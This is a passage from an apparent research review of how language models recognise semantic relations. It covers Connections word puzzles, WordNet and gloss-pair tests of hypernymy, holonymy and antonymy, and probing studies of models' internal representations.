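In the shuffled version, each wall keeps its first group and gets three new ones from three other walls. The connections are as difficult as before. The planted overlaps are gone, though groups occasionally overlap by chance.

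The WordNet version uses new groups. A program looks up the words on a wall, finds synsets with at least five members and picks four words from each. One group is *gibe, shaft, jibe, barb*, all words for a cutting remark. About 70 walls didn't yield enough groups, so the researchers filled the gaps with ordinary categories such as furniture.

The table shows how many of the 494 walls each system solved. The last row covers programs that group words only by similarity, much as word2vec matched nouns to categories.

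| System | Original | Shuffled | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 6 | 59 | 471 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0 | 5 | 337 |
| Best similarity program | 1 | 13 | 256 |

Shuffling the groups raised GPT-4's score tenfold, so the planted misleading words mattered. But GPT-4 still failed on 88% of the shuffled walls. Misleading words can't be the main reason for those failures, which must come mostly from the difficulty of the connections and from having to answer without intermediate steps.

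"Fixation" is also probably the wrong word. A similarity program has no first idea to get stuck on, yet shuffling helped it proportionally at least as much as it helped GPT-4. The best such program found 89 correct groups on the original walls and 249 after shuffling, while GPT-4 went from 239 to 595. Overlapping groups are harder to separate by any method. Nobody tested people on the altered walls, so we don't know whether the planted words mislead people less than they mislead models.

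The WordNet version both removes the misleading words and replaces every kind of connection with synonymy or a simple category. The simpler connections make the puzzle much easier. Neither the shuffled walls nor the WordNet walls have planted overlaps, but the similarity programs solved at most 13 of the shuffled walls and as many as 256 of the WordNet walls. Most of GPT-4's rise from 59 to 471 is therefore probably due to the simpler connections, some of which are as simple as two spellings of the same word, such as "gibe" and "jibe".

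Even so, 471 out of 494 is strong evidence that GPT-4 could recognise synonyms without any hint to look for them. Its score fell to between 279 and 378 when the prompt included worked examples, while GPT-3.5's rose as high as 428. GPT-4 can't have known fewer synonyms after seeing an example, so the number of solved walls must also depend on how the model responds to the prompt.

Guerra-Solano, Li and Li (2025) provide data in *Think Globally, Group Locally* that can separate the two effects more clearly. They tested models on *New York Times* puzzles as published and on puzzles made by shuffling the same groups. They also had English speakers write simpler groups, such as professions and American holidays, and combined these at random into puzzles. All the puzzles in the table have four groups of four words. The score gives partial credit, so a group with three of its four words right counts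 as 0.75.

| Model | Simple groups, random | *Times* groups, shuffled | *Times* puzzles as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.943 | 0.813 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.886 | 0.708 | 0.642 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.874 | 0.594 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.776 | 0.606 | 0.610 |

The difference between the first two columns comes mainly from harder connections, which lowered every model's score by 13 to 28 points. The difference between the last two columns comes from the planted overlaps, which lowered GPT-4's score by another 11 points but didn't change Llama-3-8B's. The scores of two other small models rose or fell by at most 2 points.

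One explanation is that a false group can mislead a model only if the model detects the connection between its words. A model that doesn't connect "Jazz" with basketball won't be led by that connection to group it with the Celtics. But the small models' scores also had less room to drop, since random groups would score between 0.4 and 0.5 on this measure.

Guerra-Solano and colleagues also estimated how many words in each game fit more than one group. GPT-4 averaged 0.977 on the games with the least overlap and 0.859 on those with the most. Part of this decline may be due to the size of the games, because games with more groups offer more chances for overlap and are harder anyway.

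### Connections that a lexical database doesn't record

Only one connection on the wall with the swimming words, that a Bramley is a kind of apple, is of a type that WordNet is built around. Two others depend on names, and the swimming group depends on a missing word. To find out how common each type is, Samadarshi and colleagues had three linguists sort the 1,752 groups from 438 *New York Times* puzzles by the knowledge each group requires. The table's example for fixed phrases comes from the wall, and its last column compares each type with what WordNet contains.

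| Type of connection | Share of groups | Example | Recorded in WordNet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic relations, such as synonymy and "kind of" | 60% | followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep (conformists) | Often |
| Facts about the world | 15% | Globe, Mirror, Post, Sun (newspapers) | Some names |
| Associations | 8% | Mars, strawberry (red things) | Not as links |
| Spelling, sound or word parts | 3% | answer, two, wrist, wrong (silent "w") | No |
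| Fixed phrases | 10% | costume, gala, goggles, pool (swimming …) | Some phrases, but no link between them |
| Form and meaning together | 5% | book, gram, in, tube (ends of social media names) | No |

The types are listed from easiest to hardest, based on the overall results of five models from 2024. The models did best on semantic relations and worst on groups that combine form and meaning. No model reached 50% on any type, though a group counted only if the model also explained it correctly. Todd and colleagues likewise note that the hardest group often requires reading words in unusual ways or as parts of longer phrases.

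This order fits the idea that models handle the relations in a lexical database better than wordplay, but the scores for each type also depend partly on the other groups in the same puzzle, because a misplaced word always spoils at least two groups. If a model misses that "gala" can follow "swimming" and leaves it with the apples, it also gets the apple group wrong, even if it can recognize apple varieties.

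The 60% also overstates how many of these groups a program could build from WordNet. The linguists counted the conformists group as a semantic relation, but a taxonomy classifies lemmings as rodents. Calling a person who follows the crowd a "lemming" is a figure of speech, and a program couldn't find that meaning in a database that records only the literal sense.

### Reasoning models and puzzles with extra words

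In 2024 these puzzles were still difficult for the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the five that Samadarshi and colleagues tested, completely solved 18% of the puzzles. Twelve people with little or no experience of the game found an average of 1.37 groups per puzzle, while Claude found 1.52 on the same puzzles. Five regular players averaged 3.06, compared with 1.78 for Claude. The players and Claude each had one attempt, so these comparisons are fairer than the one with the television contestants.

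*NYT-Connections* (2025), which tested six models, reports that prompting a model to reason step by step had only a limited effect and helped less as the puzzles got harder. GPT-4 still scored nearly 30% below people.

Models trained to reason at length did far better. On a benchmark of *New York Times* puzzles that the developer lechmazur maintains on GitHub, OpenAI's o1 had scored 90.7 by February 2025. The benchmark was becoming too easy, partly because the words left over after a solver finds three groups must form the fourth. A harder version therefore adds up to four extra words to each puzzle that fit none of its groups, so the solver also has to separate the fourth group from the extra words.

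OpenAI's o1-pro scored highest on the harder version, at 82.5. The extra words make the puzzle harder in a different way from the planted ones, because they don't belong to the puzzle and so aren't candidates for any true group.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode on and off. It solved 50.8% of the puzzles with reasoning and 27.3% without. Both figures are higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18%, although more of the solutions were probably online by the time Qwen3 was trained.

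Comparing a model's results with reasoning switched on and off can understate how much writing out the steps helps, because the model may still write out steps when reasoning is off. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used recent word puzzles to test reasoning models, found that many models with reasoning off still wrote very long answers that went through all the common categories.

Deshpande and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a simplified form of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single word as a clue to several others. This training did not improve the model's results on Connections, even though it is direct practice in finding what words have in common. The share of puzzles solved fell from 50.8% to 47.2% with reasoning on and stayed the same with it off.

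The researchers attribute the drop to overthinking. The trained model reasoned for longer and broke the rule that each word belongs to one group 17 times, compared with 7 times before training. If they counted every violation, those 10 extra violations can't fully explain the drop, because the percentages imply that the model solved about 23 fewer puzzles out of about 650. Still, the result suggests that the model's remaining difficulty wasn't mainly a lack of associations. The simplified Codenames had few rules, so it gave the model little practice in the other half of the task, fitting sixteen words into four groups without using any twice.

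There is less evidence about *Only Connect* itself. The blogger Shubham describes how Ingram, a European AI lab, tested GPT-5 on the show's questions and found that models gave more correct answers the longer they reasoned. The test had no clear comparison with people, and the answers to past episodes are freely available online, so the result is weak evidence of how models would do on a new wall.

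Researchers still use Connections to study small models. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a collection of tips to choose from. In 68% of runs, the model chose a tip to check whether seemingly unrelated words can all come before or after the same word, which is how to find the swimming group. In 45% of runs, it chose a tip to test every possible grouping when a word fits several categories, which is how to decide where "gala" belongs. These figures don't measure how much the tips improved the model's answers.

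## Naming the relation between two definitions, in both orders

A player can sort the words on a wall correctly without being able to name what connects them. In another kind of test, the model receives two words that WordNet links, and its whole task is to say how they are connected, for example whether one is the opposite of the other or a part of it.

The relation between two words often depends on which of their meanings is intended. "Day" can mean the time between sunrise and sunset, which makes it the opposite of "night". It can also mean a period of 24 hours, in which case night is part of it. Either answer is defensible, but an answer key normally has only one.

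*The CogALex Shared Task on Monolingual and Multilingual Identification of Semantic Relations* (Xiang, Chersoni and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition with the same problem. Systems had to decide whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a hyponym and its hypernym, or unrelated. The best system reached an F1 of only 0.517 in English, and all three systems got the same 287 of the 1,738 English pairs wrong. One of these was "fan" and "blow on", which the answer key lists as synonyms. They are synonyms only if "fan" is a verb. Someone thinking of a football fan could reasonably call them unrelated, as the systems did.

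### How often opposites share a sentence

If opposites appear together unusually often, a model could also learn to answer "antonym" from co-occurrence, without comparing the words' meanings. To find out how strong this cue is, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, searched 17.7 million sentences of American English for 25,115 pairs of related words from WordNet.

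Their measure compares the observed number of sentences (O) with the number expected if the two words occurred independently (E):

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

The sum covers sentences with both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. Suppose two words each occur in 100 of 1,000 sentences. By chance they would share 10. If they share 30, the observed counts are 30, 70, 70 and 830, the expected counts are 10, 90, 90 and 810, and G² is about 36. A G² above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level, the level the researchers used.

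| Nouns related by | Average G² | Average distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 11,144 | 15 |
| Holonymy | 1,819 | 22 |
| Synonymy | 628 | 25 |
| Hypernymy | 406 | 26 |
| No relation | 19 | 30 |

There are only 97 antonym pairs among the nouns, so a few extreme scores inflate their average. "Man" and "woman" score above 100,000, as do "child" and "parent". But antonyms also have the highest upper and lower quartiles, which extreme pairs hardly affect, and they score highest for verbs, adjectives and adverbs too. They also have a slight tendency to appear in a fixed order, with the more frequent word first.

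These counts support the explanation in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) of why models succeed with antonyms in fill-in-the-blank sentences. They don't prove that models rely on the cue. To test that, researchers need questions in which the two words don't appear.

### Two definitions and five labels

In October 2026, Zhihan Cao, Adam Nohejl and Hitomi Yanaka published *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, which replaces each word with its gloss. A gloss describes a single sense, so "day" is no longer ambiguous. The researchers also dropped every pair in which a gloss contains the word it defines. This excluded pairs with "chrysanthemum", for example, because its English gloss mentions the genus *Chrysanthemum*.

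Showing definitions instead of words weakens the co-occurrence cue but may not remove it, because a capable model can often work out a word from its definition. A gloss may also name the category directly. For example, the gloss for "trousers" begins with "a garment", which is a strong hint if the other gloss defines "garment".

The prompt labels the two glosses Sense A and Sense B. The model answers with a single digit to indicate whether B is a hypernym, hyponym, antonym, holonym or meronym of A. A separate prompt presents the same glosses in the opposite order. The model gets credit only if both answers are right.

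Suppose the two senses are trousers ("a garment extending from the waist to the knee or ankle") and garment ("an article of clothing"). The correct answer is "hypernym" when garment is Sense B and "hyponym" when trousers are. Two answers are consistent if each is the inverse of the other, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Answer when garment is Sense B | Answer when trousers are Sense B | Outcome |
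|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | Hyponym | Correct and consistent |
| Hypernym | Hypernym | One answer correct, inconsistent |
| Hyponym | Hypernym | Both wrong, but consistent |
| Antonym | Holonym | Both wrong and inconsistent |

In the third row, the model's answer changes with the order, as it should, but the two answers are the wrong way round. Answering "antonym" in both orders would also be wrong but consistent, because antonymy is its own inverse.

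The idea of using glosses came from *SenseRel* (Cassotti and colleagues, 2026), which also asks models how two definitions are related, but uses two definitions of the same word. Many such senses share a history, often because one grew out of the other by metaphor, as when people named the computer mouse after the animal. Trousers and garments have no such history, so a model's success on one test may not carry over to the other. *SenseRel* also mainly scores whether the model picks the right relation, and that score does not include the relation's direction.

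### The pairs and the scoring

The sense pairs come from Cygnet, a resource that combines more than 40 wordnets. Each sense has a gloss in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese, so the two glosses can be in any of 25 language combinations. With two orders for each combination, a model gives about 153,000 answers.

The 3,069 pairs are very unevenly distributed:

| Relation | Pairs | Parts of speech |
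|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 2,332 | 2,199 noun pairs, 133 verb pairs |
| Holonymy | 659 | All nouns |
| Antonymy | 78 | 35 noun, 21 verb and 22 adjective pairs |

Synonyms are missing because words in the same synset share a gloss, and a model could tell that two identical definitions mean the same.

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka calculate an F1 score for each relation and then average the three scores. For a given relation:

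F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The 78 antonym pairs are 2.5% of the data but determine a third of the overall score. Because they are rare, mistaking even a small share of the other pairs for antonyms greatly lowers a model's F1 score for antonymy. A model that identifies 62 of the 78 but mistakes 60 of the other 2,991 pairs for antonyms has an F1 of only 0.62. With worked examples in the prompt, the 17 models got 73% of antonym pairs right on average, but their F1 scores for antonymy averaged only about 0.35.

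A model that always answers "antonym" would score 0.05. With worked examples, EuroMoE, a small European model, gave "antonym" as 99% of its valid answers and also scored 0.05. That score was still significantly better than the random baseline, which scored 0.00 on antonymy because it guesses each label about as often as it occurs in the data.

### Results for 17 models

Fifteen of the models are open and two are from OpenAI. The researchers tested them with reasoning mode off, first zero-shot and then with five worked examples, one for each label. For comparison, they trained a small neural classifier on part of the data. No sense appeared in both its training and test pairs, and it received each training pair in only one order, so it had no examples of the label changing when the order does.

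| Model | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Overall | Overall, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
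| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 | – |
| Random baseline | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | – |

No model reached an overall score of 0.5. In each setting, only eight of the 17 models did significantly better than the random baseline. One model beat the trained classifier zero-shot, and two beat it when given examples.

Holonymy is the main reason even the top models score low overall. A model that scores near zero on one of three relations can't get much above 0.67 overall, even if it is perfect on the other two. GPT-5.6 Luna's average on antonymy and hypernymy alone is 0.72. No model beat the trained classifier on holonymy in either setting, and the best model score was 0.20, from GPT-5.6 Terra with worked examples.

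Some of the lowest scores reflect a failure to follow the instructions. In the zero-shot setting, Gemma 4 12B answered with a digit from 1 to 5 only 19% of the time, and Marco-Nano did so only 224 times. The researchers counted every other response as wrong, so these two models' overall scores of 0.04 and 0.00 are very weak evidence about what they have learned.

### The same answer in both orders

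Averaged over all 17 models, the percentages of pairs with each outcome were as follows:

| Relation | Examples | Both right | One right | Both wrong, consistent | Both wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | None | 50 | 21 | 1 | 28 |
| Antonymy | Five | 73 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| Hypernymy | None | 22 | 39 | 13 | 27 |
| Hypernymy | Five | 18 | 44 | 17 | 21 |
| Holonymy | None | 3 | 18 | 27 | 52 |
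| Holonymy | Five | 4 | 26 | 24 | 46 |

For hypernymy, the model most often got only one of the two orders right. In 68% of these cases zero-shot, and 74% with examples, it gave the same label in both orders, such as "hypernym" both times. This amounts to saying that trousers are a kind of garment and a garment is a kind of trousers.

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka suggest that the answers stayed the same in both orders because models have a limited grasp of which relations are symmetric. They argue that language models' general sensitivity to input order can't explain the pattern, since it should make answers change with the order. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that models' internal representations reflect the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, which would fit with this explanation.

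A simpler explanation is that some models favour one label whatever the glosses are. In the zero-shot setting, 90% of Marco-Mini's valid answers were "hyponym", as were 83% of EuroLLM-22B's. A model that always answers "hyponym" gets exactly one order right for every hypernymy pair and gives the same label in both orders, without treating the relation as symmetric or asymmetric. The 68% and 74% are averages over models, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from models like these.

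Five worked examples in the prompt were enough to give GPT-5.6 Luna such a preference. The test uses every pair in both orders, so "hypernym" and "hyponym" appear equally often in the correct answers. Zero-shot, Luna's answers were fairly balanced, with 52% "hypernym" and 40% "hyponym". With the examples, they shifted to 23% and 58%, and its hypernymy score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. As with GPT-4 on the WordNet walls, the examples must have changed how the model responded rather than what it knew.

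Strict scoring also lowers the results more for some relations than for others. If every answer counted separately, the zero-shot accuracy implied by the table would be about 61% for antonymy, 42% for hypernymy (nearly double its strict score) and 12% for holonymy. Holonymy would still be below the 20% expected from choosing among the five labels at random.

The score also favors antonymy over the other relations. A model can get full credit for an antonym pair by giving the same label in both orders, whereas a hypernymy pair requires two different labels.

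### Parts mistaken for kinds

When models gave consistent but wrong answers about a whole and its part, they most often labelled the whole a hypernym of the part, as if a finger were a kind of hand (59% of these cases zero-shot and 44% with examples). They labelled the whole a hyponym much less often (15% and 17%). The models therefore often recognised which sense includes the other, but not whether the included sense is a part or a type.

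Linguists have long noted that the "kind of" and "part of" relations are similar, since both divide something larger into something smaller. Cao, Yamada and colleagues mention collective nouns as an especially unclear case, because people can call a table either a kind of furniture or a part of the furniture. But they also describe a 1984 experiment in which people sorted word pairs by relation. Part-whole pairs formed their own cluster, while "kind of" pairs ended up closer to synonyms. At least in that experiment, people distinguished the two relations better than the models do here.

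The technical terms could explain the errors, since "holonym" is a rare word. With zero-shot prompting, about 0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers were "holonym" and 2% were "meronym", although each is correct about 11% of the time. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka tested this explanation by replacing the terms with plain descriptions, such as "a whole that contains Sense A as a part". Gemma 4 26B's accuracy was 0.434 with the technical terms and 0.437 with the descriptions.

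That is good evidence for this one model. Holonymy pairs make up about a fifth of the data, so a large improvement on them would have noticeably raised the model's overall accuracy unless it got worse on other pairs. But the researchers tried this with only one of the 17 models, Gemma 4 26B, which scored 0.00 on holonymy in the main zero-shot test. Terra, which had some success with holonymy, might have gained more from plain wording.

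Models do much better when the question uses words instead of glosses and requires only a yes or no. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) asked GPT-4 questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If it answered correctly, they asked whether the car is a part of the wheel. It got credit only if it was right in both orders, so it couldn't succeed just by associating wheels with cars. On pairs from ConceptNet, it was right in both orders 69% of the time with questions and 66% with true-or-false statements.

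GPT-4 was also better at producing parts than at judging them. When it listed an object's parts, 97.5% of those the researchers checked were correct. But when they turned its lists into questions, it answered correctly in both orders for only 81% of the parts. Although GPT-4 is several years old, that 81% is far higher than the 3% of holonymy pairs that the 2026 models got right in both orders on average. The two tests differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but a score near zero on the gloss test doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about parts.

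### When the wording reverses the direction

Explaining a label helps only if the explanation matches how the answer key uses that label. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested five small open models on pairs of inverse relations within sentences. One sentence mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model must give the relation from Aage to Niels, and then from Niels to Aage, choosing each time from "child", "father" and an unrelated option.

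On one of the two datasets, the average score was 35% in one direction and 54% in the other. On the second, the scores in the two directions were about equal. Adding a description of each relation did not reliably help.

The descriptions may have failed largely because of their wording, not the models. The correct answer for Aage to Niels is "child", presumably because Aage is the child of Niels. But the description of "child" reads "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". If Aage is the subject, this makes Niels the child, and a model that followed the description would be marked wrong. The gloss test is clearer because each option is a full sentence, such as "Sense B is a hypernym of Sense A".

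### The pull towards antonymy

More than half of the consistent errors on hypernymy pairs were "antonym" in both orders (52% zero-shot and 64% with examples). The scoring exaggerates this pattern because "antonym" is the only one of the five labels that is its own inverse. A model that repeats a wrong answer in both orders therefore counts as consistent only if that answer is "antonym", while repeating "meronym", for example, counts as inconsistent. EuroMoE, which almost always answered "antonym", also raises the average.

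Even so, stronger models chose antonymy too often. It is the right answer 2.5% of the time, but in the zero-shot setting it made up 6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, 12% of Gemma 4 31B's and 21% of Terra's.

Because the words are no longer in the question, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka doubt that co-occurrence is the main cause here. They point out that opposites are alike in most respects and differ in one. Hot and cold, for example, are both temperatures. A hypernym and its hyponym are also similar but different. If a model recognises this but misses that one sense is more general, "antonym" fits best. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to add "sister term" to the labels. A skirt and trousers are similar but different without being opposites, so a model with this weakness should often call them antonyms.

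### Reasoning mode and the missing human scores

The researchers switched reasoning off because some of the models don't have it and because they wanted to measure knowledge rather than reasoning ability. But without reasoning, a model has to identify two senses, find the relation, work out its direction and match it to a digit before writing anything. Reasoning mode might help, as it did for small models on FrameBench.

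Reasoning might help less with choosing between labels, since models still had difficulty naming FrameNet's frames with it on. The gloss test scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do when free to reason, especially on hypernymy, where direction is the main difficulty.

Nobody has given the test to people. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka explain that it would require annotators fluent in both languages of every pair, such as Greek and Japanese. They argue that the glosses must contain enough information, because the trained classifier did fairly well. But the classifier scored only 0.31 on holonymy, and it may have learned from training how WordNet uses its labels. Its results show that the glosses contain some information about the relation, but not whether a careful reader could get 60% or 95% of the pairs right. Testing English speakers on English glosses alone would answer much of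 this question.

### The same senses in five languages

Earlier multilingual tests used different word pairs for each language. In the 2020 competition, the best system scored 0.881 in Chinese but 0.500 in German and 0.477 in Italian. Xiang and colleagues found that the relations in the Chinese data were more clearly distinct, so the gap may come from the data rather than the languages. The gloss test avoids this problem by using the same senses in every language.

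To measure how much a model's score depends on the languages, the researchers divide the standard deviation of its 25 scores by their mean. For the seven models that beat the random baseline in both settings, the result was between 6% and 19%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest zero-shot value, 5.9%, so its scores typically varied by about 0.03 around an average of 0.48. Its average score on holonymy was 0.01, so it must have done poorly on that relation in every language.

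The researchers suspect the results are so even because dictionary definitions follow a similar style across languages. The glosses average 10 to 13 words in all five languages, and most are built around a noun. The languages may also be more alike in this dataset than in ordinary text, because the Japanese glosses are translations from English, and the Greek, Romanian and Turkish wordnets all come from the BalkaNet project.

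## Whether models' internal states encode the relations

All the scores in the gloss test come from a model's answers, which can mislead in either direction. A model can get the trousers question right just by choosing the most general option. It can also answer wrongly even when its internal calculations contain the information needed for the right answer. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a text.

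Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model always answered "yes", which was right half the time. But a simple classifier that received the model's internal numbers scored valid conclusions above invalid ones about 96% of the time. Most of this information also reached the model's output, where "yes" usually led "no" by more when the conclusion was valid, but "yes" led every time. When the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if its lead was large enough, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

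Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap with sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves, although "Mary" is closer to the verb. On one task, a small Qwen3 model chose the right person for 25% of these sentences, while a classifier given the model's internal states got 90% right. The test had only 24 such sentences, and the 90% is the best result across layers and combinations of words, so the true gap is probably smaller.

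### Probing classifiers

At each layer, a language model represents every word as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). A probing classifier, or probe, is a separate program that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers, without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a set of weights for each possible label. For each label, it multiplies the numbers by that label's weights and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total.

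One limitation of probing, reviewed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that a probe may memorise words, as the older hypernymy classifiers did. Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to recognise hypernyms from BERT's internal states. It scored over 90% when its training data had included the more specific word of each pair, but under 60% when both words were new. Different spellings of a word can also leak information. The main analysis in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) could put "dog" in the training data and "Dog" in the test data, so the researchers repeated it with all forms of a word in the same set. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, which is to give words random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising.

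The other main limitation is that a model may not use the information that a probe can read out. To test whether it does, researchers must intervene by removing or altering the information, then check whether the model's answers change.

### Four relations in three models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, applied probes to 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word happy relates to sad", averaged the model's numbers over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five labels. Guessing would give about 20%. These are the percentages of correct answers at each model's best layer:

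| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyponymy | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Hypernymy | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| Synonymy | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Unrelated | 55 | 68 | 93 |

All four relations were easier to read out from the larger models. In Llama, synonymy matched hypernymy at the best layer and scored higher on average across layers (72% against 66%), although Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest of the four.

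They also conclude that the information is concentrated in the middle layers. One of their measures is an average layer number, weighted by the probe's accuracy *a* at each layer *l*:

centre = Σ (*l* × *a*<sub>*l*</sub>) / Σ *a*<sub>*l*</sub>

The centre of accuracy across layers was near the middle of the model for every relation and model, as it would be if accuracy were the same at every layer. For each relation, the best layer beat the average layer by only 2 to 9 points, and the position of the best layer varied without a clear pattern. The relations therefore seem readable through much of the model, with no special layer for them.

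To test direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in each pair and swapped the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym". In a test with only these two relations and unrelated pairs, Llama's score fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. The smaller models showed the same imbalance. The models' internal states do encode direction, but it is evidently harder to read out than the presence of a "kind of" link. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label in either order, so it couldn't do well on both versions.

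### Altering features with a sparse autoencoder

A single number inside a model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's numbers into a much longer list of features and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. Training also penalises using many features at once, so most features are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something specific, such as a topic or a type of word.

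Diera and Scherp used existing autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer. For each relation in Llama, they picked the 256 features to which a probe gave the most weight. They added these features to unrelated pairs, to find out whether the probe would now detect the relation, and removed them from related pairs:

| Relation | Unrelated pairs newly given this label (percentage points) | Related pairs that lost the correct label (%) |
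|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 | 62 |
| Hyponymy | 75 | 41 |
| Hypernymy | 69 | 35 |
| Synonymy | 66 | 24 |

Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. Hypernymy was easy to add but hard to remove. Diera and Scherp take this as a sign that many features encode it redundantly. Hyponymy seems to depend on fewer features. The difference between 35% and 41% is small, but removing the features also reduced the probe's preference for the right label about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy.

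As Diera and Scherp acknowledge, these results describe the probe's output, not Llama's answers. Some effect was also inevitable, because a linear probe multiplies features by weights and adds the results, so changing the features with the largest weights must change the total. The experiment shows that the probe gets much of its information from a fairly small share of the features, but not that Llama uses those features to answer questions about opposites or categories.

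### Words from separate sentences

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (July 2026), Cao and colleagues took nouns from articles in which people had marked each word's WordNet sense, and paired nouns from different sentences so that the model never processed the two together. Any recognisable relation between "gym" in one sentence and "building" in another must therefore come from how the model represents each word separately.

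Their probe has a table of weights *M* for each relation *r*, with one weight for every combination of a number from word *w* and a number from word *v*:

score<sub>*r*</sub>(*w*, *v*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *M*<sub>*r*</sub>[*i*, *j*] × *v*<sub>*j*</sub>

Because the two words' numbers are multiplied together, this probe can register how the words fit. The older classifiers that added a separate score for each word could not. Geometrically, the probe uses *w* to draw a boundary for each relation and checks which side *v* is on. Cao and colleagues again kept the training and test vocabularies apart. They also subtracted the score of a probe trained on random numbers, which can learn only how common each relation is. The resulting F1 scores were as follows, with fastText, an older system that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, as a baseline:

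| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that words in "kind of" and "part of" relations occupy relatively clear regions, while synonyms have no comparable region. These regions are clear only by comparison, since no relation reached 0.30. Telling that two words were unrelated was much easier than telling how they were related.

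The probe scored even lower on direction. For Llama, its score for getting a pair right in both orders was 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.07 for holonymy, again after subtracting the random probe's score. Although the probe had trained only on direct links, it also scored above the random probe on indirect links of two to eight hops in Llama, with scores that declined as the distance grew.

### What the structure consists of

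A hierarchy inside a model can arise from word co-occurrence, without a special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance and falls as it grows, the main directions of variation in the words' representations will separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In an example with organisms, one direction separated animals from plants, and others separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same pattern appeared in word2vec and in the output layer of Gemma 2B.

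Co-occurrence can therefore produce structure that researchers probing a model could mistake for a separately learned "kind of" relation. It may also help explain why the direction of the relation is hard to read out. The distance from "bird" to "animal" is the same as from "animal" to "bird", so this statistic is more useful for identifying which branch a word belongs to than for telling which of two words is more general.

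Part-whole relations seem to be encoded less uniformly. For about 1,000 pairs, Proietti and Lenci subtracted Llama 2's numbers for a whole from its numbers for the part. If the model had one general way of encoding parts, these differences should all point in a similar direction. About 70% pointed at least slightly towards the average direction, but only 10% to 14% did so more strongly than the best-aligned random pair. Within a single category the agreement was much better:

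| Pairs | Alignment with their own category's direction | Alignment with the other categories' directions |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of vehicles | 33 | −2 to −1 |
| Parts of mammals | 34 | −2 to 9 |
| Parts of buildings | 32 | −2 to 4 |
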